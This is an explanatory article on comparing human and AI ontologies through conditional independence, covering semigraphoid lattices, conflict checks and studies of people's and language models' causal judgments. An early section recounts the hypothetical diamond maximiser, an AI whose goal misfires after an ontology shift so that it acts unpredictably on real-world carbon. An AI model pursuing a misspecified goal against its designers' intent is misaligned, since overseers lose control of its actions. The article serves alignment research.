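# Comparing human and AI ontologies through conditional independence

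## What it means to compare two ontologies by their independences

An agent's ontology is the set of variables it uses to model the world, together with the dependencies it assumes among them. A person and an AI system can have different ontologies for the same situation. A doctor on a hospital ward thinks in terms of infections, fevers and coughs. A program trained on the ward's records to predict which patients will get worse may use quantities that have no name in medicine, and may have no single quantity for infection. Checking the program's reasoning, or giving it a goal, requires knowing how the two sets of variables relate. The program's variables might be more detailed or blurred versions of the doctor's, or the two models might contradict each other. One way to find out would be to list which variables each side treats as irrelevant to which others, and compare the lists.

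Board games provide some real cases of mismatch. AlphaGo, a Go program, surprised top players with its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suspect that the move reflected some general pattern for which people still have no concept. People can learn some concepts that are foreign to them, however. The same paper describes how other researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a later program, and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

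### The diamond maximiser

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what human concepts refer to inside an AI's differently organised model of the world. The usual example is the diamond maximiser, from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). The programmers want an AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. They choose diamond because the amount of it seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition involves no ethics and hardly any vagueness.

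Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but have never heard of the nucleus. In the AI's model, each atom is a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers write a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which counts the type-6 records with exactly four type-6 neighbours. Then the AI runs into experiments that only nuclear and quantum physics can explain. A person would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but nothing in the utility function makes the AI do the same.

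Arbital's version of the AI has unlimited computing power but can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. The simplest such world that fits the new evidence contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, and we can't predict what it would do to the carbon in our own world.

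The example mixes two difficulties. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or the programmers may know and still be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model. The second seems more pressing. A practical AI would model the world at several levels of detail, using wings to design aircraft and atoms to do chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. In any case, a modern neural network has no type-6 records, because training sets its internal quantities and nobody labels them.

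Some of the difficulty is about values, which comparing models can't resolve. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12, and the people who wanted diamonds must decide whether a carbon-14 diamond counts.

### Observables, latents and conditional independence

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as a temperature or whether a patient has a cough. An observable is a variable that both agents can measure and identify as the same thing, such as a thermometer reading. A latent is a variable in an agent's model that nobody observes directly. Infection is a latent for a doctor who has no test for it and infers it from symptoms. The carbon atoms in the diamond maximiser's model are also latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this division to develop their mathematics of translation between agents. They consider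 two agents that make the same predictions about the observables but have their own latents.

Conditional independence is a relation among three variables, or three groups of them. The variable a is independent of b given c if, once c is known, learning b does not change the probabilities for a. Statisticians write this as a ⟂ b | c, which means P(a | b, c) = P(a | c).

A common cause gives the standard example. In these invented figures for 1,000 patients, infection makes both fever and cough more likely.

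| Patients | With fever | Of these, coughing | Without fever | Of these, coughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected (400) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Not infected (600) | 60 | 12 (20%) | 540 | 108 (20%) |
| Whole ward (1,000) | 360 | 192 (53%) | 640 | 168 (26%) |

Over the whole ward, 53% of patients with a fever have a cough, compared with 26% of those without a fever, so the two symptoms are dependent. Among infected patients, a cough is equally common with or without a fever, and the same is true among uninfected patients. Once the doctor knows whether a patient has the infection, knowing whether they have a fever gives no more information about whether they have a cough, which is written fever ⟂ cough | infection. The dependence in the bottom row comes entirely from mixing the two groups, one of which has more of both symptoms.

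A program with no variable for infection could match the bottom row exactly but have nothing that makes the link disappear. So two agents can agree on every prediction about the observables and still have different ontologies.

Real-world variables seldom satisfy a conditional independence statement exactly. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) points out that an agent who asserts a conditional independence usually means that two events are almost independent given the third.

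### Chains, forks and colliders

A long list of independences is hard to read, but a Bayesian network can show it as a diagram. Each variable is a dot, and arrows connect the dots so that following them never leads back to the starting dot. Each variable is independent of all the variables that can't be reached from it by following the arrows, given the variables whose arrows point directly into it. Larger networks combine three small patterns.

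In a chain, such as exposure → infection → fever, knowing about exposure helps the doctor predict fever, but it doesn't help further once the doctor knows whether the patient is infected. The table shows a fork, fever ← infection → cough, where the outer variables also become independent given the middle one.

A collider behaves the opposite way. In infection → fever ← heatstroke, the two causes are independent but become dependent once their common effect is known. Suppose that infection and heatstroke each affect one patient in ten, independently, and that either one always causes a fever and nothing else does. Then 19% of patients have a fever, and 53% of those have an infection. If the doctor learns that a feverish patient has heatstroke, the probability of infection falls back to 10%, because heatstroke already explains the fever.

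The chain and the fork give the same list of independences, so the list cannot show which way their arrows point. *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* (Taeb, Guo and Henckel, 2025) restates the general result that two networks give the same list exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. This limits the method, because an agent for whom infection causes fever and an agent for whom fever causes infection could give identical lists.

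Two networks can be nearly identical by a count of mismatched arrows and still imply very different independences. *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (Wahl and Runge, 2024) gives two networks that differ only in the direction of one arrow. In the first, all the variables are dependent on one another. In the second, the reversed arrow creates a collider in the middle, which makes everything to its left independent of everything to its right.

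### Why independences, and what they leave out

Independences do not depend on names or units. A temperature reading has the same independences in Fahrenheit as in Celsius, and any other recoding that keeps distinct values distinct also preserves them. An analyst does not need to know what a program calls its variables, or whether it names them at all. Independences also reflect how an agent divides the world into parts. An agent that accepts a ⟂ b | c treats a as something it can think about without b, as long as it keeps track of c. The 2013 paper provides a precedent for counting this as part of an ontology. It defines an ontology as the language for describing a system plus the structural assumptions in the model, and for a pair of coins those assumptions include the independence of the tosses.

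Comparing labels would miss cases where two agents use the same word for different concepts, or connect the same concepts differently. Hewitt and colleagues assume that word meanings differ in this way, and expect, for example, a machine's notion of sentiment to differ from the human one. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) provides some evidence that connections can differ too. On an artificial diagnosis task, several language models relied on similar concepts, but the causal graphs that the researchers recovered from them differed.

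Similarity scores measure how close together a system's internal representations lie, so they would miss distinctions that the system acts on but that barely affect those distances. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, traced words like "bank" through the layers of three language models. The representations of the two meanings were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late layers, where the models' next-word predictions diverged most. Transplanting a late-layer representation from one sentence into the other changed the prediction to match, so the models were still using the distinction to predict the next word.

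Scores comparing different networks can also rise simply because the networks are wider or deeper, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. After they corrected for this, the agreement that remained was about which inputs are close neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that networks also agree about which inputs are related beyond these neighbourhoods, but agree much less about distances. Either way, the scores do not show which variables a network treats as independent.

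But ignoring names can make different variables look the same. Suppose a person and a machine observe tosses of two fair coins. The person tracks the first coin and the second coin, while the machine tracks the first coin and whether the two match. Each has two independent fifty-fifty variables, so without names the two lists are identical. The difference appears only when the machine's second variable is compared with the actual coins, because given that the coins match, the first determines the second. A comparison therefore needs to relate both sets of variables to the same observables.

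### The status of the proposal

Comparing a human ontology with an AI's by their independences is a proposal with no literature of its own. As of December 2026, no publication appears to define refinement, coarsening and conflict between human and AI ontologies using the lattice of independence models, which orders the possible lists of independences over a fixed set of variables. The parts needed for such definitions exist, and mathematicians study these lattices for their own sake, as in *Self-adhesivity in lattices of abstract conditional independence models* (2024).

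Taeb and colleagues come closest to comparing ontologies by their independences. They order graphs over the same variables by inclusion of the models the graphs represent, and measure the distance between two graphs as the smallest number of elementary "refinement or coarsening" steps between them. But those steps tighten or loosen the constraints on one fixed set of variables, whereas refinement between ontologies has to mean that one set of variables determines the values of another. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) does group variables, and shows that the coarsenings of a single causal graph form a lattice, but it does not compare two agents. Wahl and Runge count the independence statements on which two graphs disagree, but they do so to test algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. In work on formal, logical ontologies, such as *da Costa and Tarski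 meet Goguen and Carnap* (2026), refinement instead concerns whether theorems carry over from one ontology to another.

Researchers comparing people with machines have mostly used tools other than conditional independence. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, place a user's understanding in a lattice of simplified versions of a robot's planning model. Each step up drops one fact, such as whether a rover's battery is above 75%, and a good explanation restores the facts the user lacks. They assume that the user's model is a sound simplification of the robot's, so the two models cannot contradict each other. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, start from a human hierarchy of concepts and check whether a model's confusions follow it, for instance whether the model mixes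 up apples with other fruit more than with motorcycles. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) comes closest to comparing independences. It fits small causal Bayesian networks to probability judgments, but the task fixes the graph beforehand, so the fit cannot reveal that an agent has a different graph.

Two papers also deal with agents whose variables differ, though neither offers the three verdicts. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) treats causal models as subjective and connects coarse ones to fine ones through maps, which it tests on a trading system with five agents. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of independence to variables at different levels of abstraction.

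Most of the mathematics is reasonably well developed, but its application to human and AI ontologies is untried. We can use a theorem about independence models to compare a person and a machine only if each list of independences accurately represents the ontology it came from.

The first step is to define refinement, coarsening and conflict exactly. The next is to obtain both lists of independences, from people by asking them, and from the AI system by asking it, watching its behaviour and examining its internals. Both lists will contain errors, and an error can look just like a disagreement. The comparison then has to handle variables at different levels of detail, and after that translate the latents that only one side has. We can judge only after these steps whether the method has found, inside the AI's model, what the programmers meant by "diamond".

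## Ordering independence models and reading off containment and conflict

Suppose a doctor and an AI system both model the treatment of a disease with three variables: the dose a patient receives, the patient's age, and whether the patient recovers. Both can measure all three, so they can differ only about which variables depend on which. If the doctor recorded age in years and the AI recorded it in decades, we would also need refinement, which relates different sets of variables. For now, we assume that the variables match exactly and that each side's list of independences has no errors.

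### Elementary statements and the semigraphoid rules

An elementary statement has the form i ⟂ j | K, where i and j are single variables and K is any set of the others, possibly empty. Three variables form three pairs, and for each pair the third variable is either in K or not, so there are six elementary statements. For example, dose ⟂ recovery means that dose and recovery are independent over all patients, and dose ⟂ recovery | age means that they are independent among patients of the same age.

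A statement about groups of variables is shorthand for several elementary ones. For example, dose ⟂ (age, recovery) means that knowing both age and recovery does not help predict the dose. It stands for four elementary statements: dose ⟂ age, dose ⟂ age | recovery, dose ⟂ recovery, and dose ⟂ recovery | age. *Representing Independence Models with Elementary Triplets* (2016) shows how to compute the union or intersection of two independence models from their elementary statements.

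An agent can't consistently accept just any set of statements, because some of them force others. Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz collected four rules of this kind in the 1980s, and a semigraphoid is a set of statements closed under all four. Studený (1994), in *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations of Stochastic Conditional Independence Models*, states them for groups of variables A, B, C and D:

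- Symmetry: if A ⟂ B | C, then B ⟂ A | C.
- Decomposition: if A ⟂ (B, C) | D, then A ⟂ C | D.
- Weak union: if A ⟂ (B, C) | D, then A ⟂ B | (C, D).
- Contraction: if A ⟂ C | D and A ⟂ B | (C, D), then A ⟂ (B, C) | D.

Decomposition is the most obvious rule. If age and recovery together give no information about the dose, then recovery alone gives none either. Contraction combines two smaller independence statements into a larger one. If age gives no information about the dose, and recovery adds none once we know the age, then age and recovery together give none.

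For elementary statements, only one rule is needed besides symmetry: i ⟂ j | K and i ⟂ l | (j, K) both hold exactly when i ⟂ l | K and i ⟂ j | (l, K) both hold. Each pair is equivalent to i ⟂ (j, l) | K. The first pair corresponds to learning j and then l, and the second to learning l and then j.

### All 22 models over three variables

Six elementary statements have 64 subsets, and 22 of these are semigraphoids. Morton, Pachter and colleagues, in *Convex Rank Tests and Semigraphoids*, use a picture that makes them easy to count. If the variables are a, b and c, the six statements label the sides of a hexagon in this order: a ⟂ b, a ⟂ c | b, b ⟂ c, a ⟂ b | c, a ⟂ c, b ⟂ c | a. Opposite sides concern the same pair of variables, once with the third variable known and once without. Under the semigraphoid rule, a set that contains two neighbouring sides must also contain the two sides opposite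 them.

A set with no neighbouring sides satisfies the rule automatically. There are 18 of these: the empty set, six single sides, nine pairs and two triples. A set with two neighbouring sides must also contain their opposites, which gives three sets of four sides. Adding a fifth side to any of these requires adding the sixth, so the only other semigraphoid is the full set. If we ignore how the variables are labelled, the 22 semigraphoids fall into ten types.

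| Statements in the model | Models of this type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Doctors choose the dose by age, and both affect recovery |
| a ⟂ b | 3 | Infection and heatstroke (a, b) are separate causes of fever (c) |
| a ⟂ b given c | 3 | Infection (c) causes both fever and cough (a, b) |
| a ⟂ b; a ⟂ b given c | 3 | Two coins (a, b) and a written record of both results (c) |
| a ⟂ b; b ⟂ c | 3 | Two fair coins (a, b) and whether they match (c), with the result of a third coin attached to both a and c |
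| a ⟂ b given c; a ⟂ c given b | 3 | Infection (a) and body temperature in Celsius (b) and in Fahrenheit (c) |
| a ⟂ b; a ⟂ c; b ⟂ c | 1 | Two fair coins and whether they match |
| Each pair independent given the third variable | 1 | One coin toss, written down three times |
| a ⟂ (b, c), which is four statements | 3 | A coin (a), and a patient's fever and cough (b, c) |
| All six | 1 | Three separate coins |

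Every row has an example, so with three variables the semigraphoids are exactly the models that probability distributions can produce. Only 11 of the 22, those in the first three rows and the last two, match a Bayesian network. An analyst who stored each agent's model as a diagram could not record the other 11, so it's safer to store the models as lists of independence statements.

With four variables there are 24 elementary statements and almost 17 million subsets of them. Boege, Bolt and Studený, in *Self-adhesivity in lattices of abstract conditional independence models*, count 26,424 semigraphoids among these subsets, of 1,512 types. Using stronger rules, they find that at most 20,968 of the semigraphoids can come from a probability distribution, so at least a fifth obey all the basic rules but cannot. For five variables they could only estimate the number of semigraphoids, at about 12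 trillion. Comparing two agents requires knowing how any two of these models relate, but not listing them all.

### Why the models form a lattice

Models over the same variables are naturally ordered by containment. One model lies below another if every independence in the first is also in the second. The model with no independences is at the bottom, and the model in which everything is independent is at the top.

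An ordering like this is a lattice if every two models have a meet, the largest model contained in both, and a join, the smallest model that contains both. The obvious candidate for the meet is the list of statements that both agents accept. If each agent's list comes from a probability distribution, does some distribution satisfy exactly the statements common to both lists?

Boege and colleagues prove that such a distribution always exists by pairing the two distributions. Suppose one machine prints random patient records following the doctor's probabilities, and another prints them following the AI's. We run the machines separately and staple each record from the first to one from the second, so every stapled record has two doses, two ages and two recoveries. We then treat the two doses as a single variable whose value is a pair, and do the same for age and recovery. An independence statement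 holds for these paired variables if and only if it holds in both original distributions.

The reason comes from the conditional mutual information I(i; j | K), which measures how much learning j reduces our uncertainty about i once we know K. It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when i ⟂ j | K. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (Guo, Yeung and Guo, 2026) uses this standard fact throughout. Because the two machines run independently, the value for the stapled records is the sum of the values for the two originals. Neither value can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both are zero.

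The coins in the fifth row of the table come from this construction. In the first distribution, a and b are fair coins and c indicates whether they match, so each pair is independent. In the second, a and c are copies of one coin and b is constant, so b is independent of the other two. Only the statements common to both distributions, a ⟂ b and b ⟂ c, hold after pairing.

The stapled records only prove that the independences both agents accept form a proper independence model, so the meet is the intersection of the two lists. They don't describe real patients or merge the agents' beliefs. When two models can each be represented by a Bayesian network, their intersection may not be. For example, if one agent thinks a is unrelated to b and c, and another thinks b is unrelated to a and c, each model has a network, but no network represents exactly what they share, which is a ⟂ b and a ⟂ b | c.

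The join is the smallest model that contains both agents' lists, and it is the intersection of all models that contain them. There is always at least one such model, because the model in which everything is independent contains every list. The intersection is itself a model by the pairing result. It consists of every statement that either agent accepts, plus everything that follows from these statements together.

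For this reason, the join can be larger than the union. If the doctor accepts only dose ⟂ age and the AI accepts only dose ⟂ recovery | age, the union contains just those two statements. They are neighbouring sides of the hexagon, so the join also contains dose ⟂ recovery and dose ⟂ age | recovery, which neither agent listed. *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (Li, 2024) gives a similar example with two networks on four variables, and another in which no single network can represent the combined knowledge.

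### From the lattice to four verdicts

The mathematics so far is established, but using it to judge containment and conflict between two agents' models is a proposal. The first difficulty is how to treat independence statements missing from a list.

If an agent has committed to exact probabilities for everything, a statement missing from its list is a denial, because every elementary statement is either true or false in a probability distribution. But a doctor may never have wondered whether dose and recovery are independent among patients of the same age, and leaving that statement off the list does not deny it. If we treated every missing statement as a denial, any difference between two lists would mean that one agent accepts a statement the other denies, so the only possible verdicts would be "equal" and "in conflict".

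The opposite policy, never treating a missing statement as a denial, also fails. If both agents supply only independences, they can never conflict, because a world in which all the variables are independent satisfies both lists. Bayesian networks, read in the usual way, have this weakness. An arrow from dose to recovery permits the two to be dependent but does not require it, so three independent coin flips satisfy every network on three variables.

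Each side therefore has to sort the elementary statements into independences it accepts, dependences it asserts, and statements it takes no position on. Asserting that dose and recovery are dependent means denying dose ⟂ recovery. Boege and colleagues set aside models that mix independences with dependences, so their lattice does not cover this step, although the step still uses its meet and join.

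We should first check each agent alone, since an agent contradicts itself if the independences it accepts imply something it denies. We then complete each agent's list of independences by adding whatever follows from it, and form the join of the two completed lists. The agents conflict if the join contains a statement that either of them denies. If they don't conflict, their models are equal when the completed lists are the same, and one model is contained in the other when its list is a proper subset of the other's. Otherwise the models are compatible but incomparable, meaning that each has an independence the other lacks.

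| Doctor accepts | Doctor denies | AI accepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| dose ⟂ age | Nothing | dose ⟂ age | Equal |
| dose ⟂ age | Nothing | dose ⟂ (age, recovery) | Doctor's model contained in the AI's |
| dose ⟂ age | Nothing | dose ⟂ recovery given age | Compatible but incomparable |
| dose ⟂ age | dose ⟂ recovery | dose ⟂ recovery given age | In conflict |

In this table the AI denies nothing. The check for conflict has to come first, because one agent's list can contain all of another's independences while the two still disagree. For example, if the doctor in the second row also denied dose ⟂ recovery, the AI's list would still contain all the doctor's independences, but the AI would accept a statement that the doctor rejects.

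The AI in the second row accepts more independences than the doctor, so its model is more restrictive. Containment doesn't make the model more detailed, since both agents use the same three variables.

If two agents are compatible, meaning that the join of their models contains no statement that either denies, then both could be right about every independence and dependence they assert. For each denied statement, some distribution satisfies all the accepted independences and breaks that statement, since otherwise the statement would be in the join. Pairing all these distributions produces a single distribution that satisfies every accepted independence and breaks every denied one. Studený uses the same kind of step to prove a theorem about pairs of statements.

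For small models, a computer can check whether a statement follows from the accepted ones. Boege and colleagues turn the semigraphoid rules into a logical formula, add the accepted statements and the negation of the statement being tested, and pass the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. If none exists, the statement follows from the accepted ones under these rules. In the worst case the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables, but they report that the solvers do very well in practice. Their largest formulas covered ten variables, with 11,520 elementary statements.

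### A conflict that neither list shows

In the last row of the table, neither agent has denied anything that the other said. The doctor holds that dose is independent of age, perhaps because the hospital gives out doses without looking at age. The doctor also holds that dose and recovery are dependent. The AI holds that dose is independent of recovery given age. The doctor has no view on that statement, and the AI has no view on either of the doctor's.

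The contraction rule reveals the conflict. Together, dose ⟂ age and dose ⟂ recovery | age imply dose ⟂ (age, recovery). Decomposition then gives dose ⟂ recovery, which the doctor denies.

For example, suppose that 80% of younger patients and 40% of older patients recover, whichever dose they receive, which fits the AI's statement. Suppose also that half of all patients are young. If dose is independent of age, then half of the patients in both the high-dose and low-dose groups are young. The recovery rate is 60% in both groups, so dose and recovery are independent.

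Dose and recovery can be dependent, as the doctor believes, only if another assumption is false. Dose might not be independent of age. If 75% of the high-dose patients and 25% of the low-dose patients were young, the recovery rates would be 70% and 50%, so dose would predict recovery even though it made no difference at any given age. Alternatively, dose might affect recovery among patients of the same age, in which case the AI is wrong. Or the doctor may be wrong that dose and recovery are dependent.

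The verdict identifies three statements that can't all be true. It doesn't show which ones are, but an analyst can check them against the hospital's records. A simple comparison of the two lists would have missed the problem, because each list contains one independence and the two neither overlap nor directly contradict each other.

### Conflicts that the rules miss

Pearl conjectured that the semigraphoid rules were complete, meaning that every semigraphoid comes from some probability distribution. Studený refuted this in 1989 by finding another valid rule. In 1992 he proved that no finite set of rules is complete, so adding rules improves the approximation but always leaves out some valid inferences.

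One of the missing rules, from his 1992 paper, uses four variables: if a ⟂ b | c, a ⟂ c | d and a ⟂ d | b, then a ⟂ c | b. To prove it, write H(a | c) for the uncertainty about a that remains once we know c. Learning something further never increases this uncertainty, and leaves it unchanged exactly when the new information is independent of a given c. The first statement therefore makes H(a | c) equal to H(a | b, c), which is at most H(a | b). Similarly, the second gives H(a | d) ≤ H(a | c), and the third gives H(a | b) ≤ H(a | d). Together, these give H(a | c) ≤ H(a | b) ≤ H(a | d) ≤ H(a | c), so all three uncertainties are equal. Then H(a | b) equals H(a | b, c), which means that a ⟂ c | b.

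The semigraphoid rules can't derive any of this, because the three starting statements already form a semigraphoid. So if the doctor accepts the first two, the AI accepts the third, and either of them denies a ⟂ c | b, they are in conflict, but the semigraphoid check won't detect it. Any conflict the rules find is real, but a result of "no conflict" may be wrong.

Studený proves that every valid rule with at most two starting statements follows from the semigraphoid rules. Applying the semigraphoid rules therefore finds every conflict that arises from one statement on each side, as in the dose example. With three variables, applying them finds every conflict, however many statements are involved. For four variables, mathematicians have worked out which models probability distributions can produce, so an exact check is possible too.

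Adding a rule that isn't always valid creates false alarms instead. Many researchers who work with graphs use a fifth rule, which infers a ⟂ b and a ⟂ c from a ⟂ b | c and a ⟂ c | b. It is valid if every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Let a be infection, and let b and c be body temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Once we know one reading, the other adds no information about infection, so both starting statements are true. From them, the fifth rule would let us conclude that temperature is unrelated to infection, which is false. If the doctor had accepted one of the starting statements and the AI the other, and both knew that infections cause fevers, we would find a conflict even though both are right.

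### Whether a program can always decide

Checking for conflict means asking whether a list of independence statements implies another one. This is the conditional independence implication problem, which remained open for decades. *On the Conditional Independence Implication Problem* (Niepert, Van Gucht and Gyssens, 2008) still described it as unresolved. *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* (Li, 2022) proved that it is undecidable, so no program can answer every case correctly. *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (Kühne and Yashfe, 2022) reached the same result.

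A second proof bears more directly on comparing two agents. A program can quickly check whether a single Bayesian network implies a given independence. It can also easily compute the meet of two networks, which is the set of independences they share, by checking each network separately. But Li's 2024 paper proves that no program can always determine whether two networks together imply a given independence, so the join cannot be computed in general. Li also shows how to construct two enormous networks for which the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot settle the question.

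This probably shouldn't worry someone comparing a doctor with an AI very much. The proofs depend on allowing any number of variables, each with any finite number of values. If we limit the number of values, the problem becomes decidable, because every independence statement turns into an equation about a finite set of probabilities. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows how hard this limited problem is, so solving it might still take far too long.

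Limiting the number of values can also break the lattice, because pairing two variables with two values each produces a variable with four. In the table of 22 models, for example, the record of the two coins' results needs four values. If the record c had only two, a ⟂ b and a ⟂ b | c could not both hold while c depended on both a and b. Given a ⟂ b | c, any link between a and b would be proportional to the product of c's links with each of them. Since a ⟂ b makes that product zero, one of c's links would have to be zero. An analyst who insists on yes-or-no variables can therefore find two agents for whom every distribution over such variables that satisfies their shared independences also satisfies a further one.

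Some quick tests avoid the general problem. Guo and colleagues give an exact test for whether one independence statement implies another. For longer lists of accepted statements, Niepert and colleagues give a test that can prove that an implication fails. It assigns to each elementary statement i ⟂ j | K every set of variables that includes K but neither i nor j. If any set assigned to the suspected conclusion is not assigned to at least one accepted statement, the conclusion doesn't follow.

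For example, dose ⟂ recovery | age has one such set, containing only age. The statement dose ⟂ recovery has two, the empty set and the set containing only age. The AI's statement does not cover the empty set, so it does not by itself imply that dose and recovery are independent. Adding dose ⟂ age covers the empty set, so the test can no longer rule out the implication, as we would expect.

A sensible procedure would run both checks. A derivation from the semigraphoid rules proves a conflict, and if the covering test rules out every denied statement, there is none. Neither check settles cases that depend on Studený's four-variable rule, because the semigraphoid rules can't derive its conclusion and the covering test can't exclude it. The verdict in such cases is "undetermined", unless the analyst has a stronger rule.

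### Equal independences with different arrows

Two models correctly judged "equal" can still have large disagreements, because different causal graphs can imply the same independences. Graphs that do so are called Markov equivalent. We can find the independences a graph implies with the d-separation test, which checks every path between two variables. Knowing a set of variables K blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in K, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in K. The graph implies i ⟂ j | K if K blocks every path between i and j.

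Three variables allow 25 different causal graphs but only 11 different lists of independences. Six of the graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables and imply no independences. Another three graphs, the fork and the two chains with age in the middle, imply only that dose ⟂ recovery | age. If a doctor had one of these three graphs and an AI had another, the verdict would be "equal".

The verdict also ignores whether an effect is helpful or harmful. If the doctor thinks that a higher dose helps patients and the AI predicts that it harms them, both treat dose and recovery as dependent, so their lists match. Comparing the probabilities would reveal this disagreement, but it might not reveal a difference in the arrows. Suppose the doctor believes that higher doses cause recovery, while in the AI's model doctors raise the dose for patients who are already recovering. The two could agree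 on every probability in the hospital's records and still disagree about what would happen if the hospital doubled everyone's dose.

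## Asking people and language models what they treat as independent

To compare which variables a doctor and an AI treat as independent, an analyst needs a list from each, and the obvious way to get one is to ask. Psychologists have asked people about small causal networks for decades, and researchers have recently asked language models the same questions.

### Two ways to ask

An analyst can ask an agent a yes-or-no question about a statement, such as whether recovery is independent of the dose among patients of the same age. The analyst adds the answer directly to the list and can count "don't know" as taking no position. But the agent has to understand the question, and most people have never heard of conditional independence. The analyst may also have to ask many questions, since eight variables already have 1,792 elementary statements.

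The alternative is to ask for probabilities and work out the independences from them. For example, an analyst can ask how likely a young patient is to recover on a high dose and on a low dose, then ask the same about an old patient. If the dose makes no difference to the answers at either age, the agent treats dose and recovery as independent given age. People can answer these questions without any training in statistics, and the answers also show how strong a dependence is and whether it is positive or negative. However, testing each independence statement takes several questions, and people may not give exactly equal numbers even when they see no connection, so the analyst has to decide how large a gap counts as a dependence. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) sets the limit at 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

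### The collider experiment

In 2017 the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published an experiment on colliders, in which two separate causes share an effect. They taught 48 undergraduates at New York University about a hypothetical economy, weather system or society. In one version of the society, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students read a short explanation of each link, and a diagram of the network stayed on the screen while they answered questions.

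In each of the 11 inference tasks, the student learned the state of one or two variables and used a slider to rate how likely another was, from 0 to 100. In three tasks, students rated the effect. In two, they rated one cause after learning whether the other was present, with no information about the effect. In the other six, they rated a cause after learning whether the effect had occurred.

Rehder and Waldmann gave no base rates and did not say how strong the links were, so no task has a single correct answer. But a collider requires the two causes to be independent whatever the numbers are. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* turns the answers into two scores, where C1 and C2 are the causes and E is the effect:

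- Markov violation: MV = |P(C1 | C2 present) − P(C1 | C2 absent)|
- Explaining away: EA = P(C1 | E present, C2 absent) − P(C1 | E present, C2 present)

A Markov violation is a judgment that two variables are dependent when the stated causal structure makes them independent, so MV should be zero. EA should be positive, because the presence of one cause makes the other less necessary to explain the effect. In the earlier fever example, a feverish patient without heatstroke must have an infection, while one with heatstroke has only the usual 10% chance of infection, so EA is 90 percentage points and MV is zero.

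The students did not treat the causes as independent. They rated each cause as more likely when the other was present, and they explained away by only about 9 points. Both results are typical. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* notes that people commit Markov violations in many kinds of experiment, however they learned about the network. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) also say that people explain away less than the causal structure predicts.

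### Language models on the same tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) rewrote the students' instructions as text prompts and gave them to four models. They compared the answers using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers are in the same order and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Agent | Correlation with students | Link between the causes, effect unknown | Explaining away |
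|---|---|---|---|
| Students | – | Positive | Weak |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Close to none | Stronger than the students' |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Slightly negative | Strongest |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | More positive than the students' | None |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | More positive than the students' | None |

The two models whose answers correlated best with the students' did not show the students' positive link between the causes, and the two that did show it correlated worst. So a high correlation with human answers does not reliably show that a model treats the same things as independent.

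The slider may account for part of the difference. It started at 50, which could have pulled the students' answers towards the middle and made their explaining away look weaker than it was, whereas the models just gave a number. This pull wouldn't explain the students' Markov violations, because two equal answers pulled towards 50 would stay equal.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* extends the comparison to more than 20 models and eight conditions. The prompts use either the original stories or random strings in place of the variable names, with or without irrelevant sentences. The models either answer with only a number or reason step by step first. Most models had MV scores near zero and explained away much more strongly than the students, though a minority linked the causes as people do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned almost the same way in all eight conditions.

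Dettki also tested OpenAI's o3 and its GPT-5 family on the original stories. Of 30 models, 27 explained away, and 24 did so more strongly than the students. Eight violated the Markov condition when they had to give a number immediately, and o3 never did.

### Containment or conflict

A model that treats the causes as independent has only one independence among the three variables, C1 ⟂ C2. The students' average answers contain none. The effect depends on both causes, the causes depend on each other, and even weak explaining away makes the causes dependent once we know the effect has occurred. The students' list is therefore at the bottom of the lattice, one step below the model's.

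Whether the two models conflict depends on how we interpret the students' unequal probabilities. If these only mean that the students haven't accepted the independence, their model is contained in the AI's. If they mean that the students are asserting a dependence, which seems the more natural interpretation, the students deny something the AI accepts, so the models conflict.

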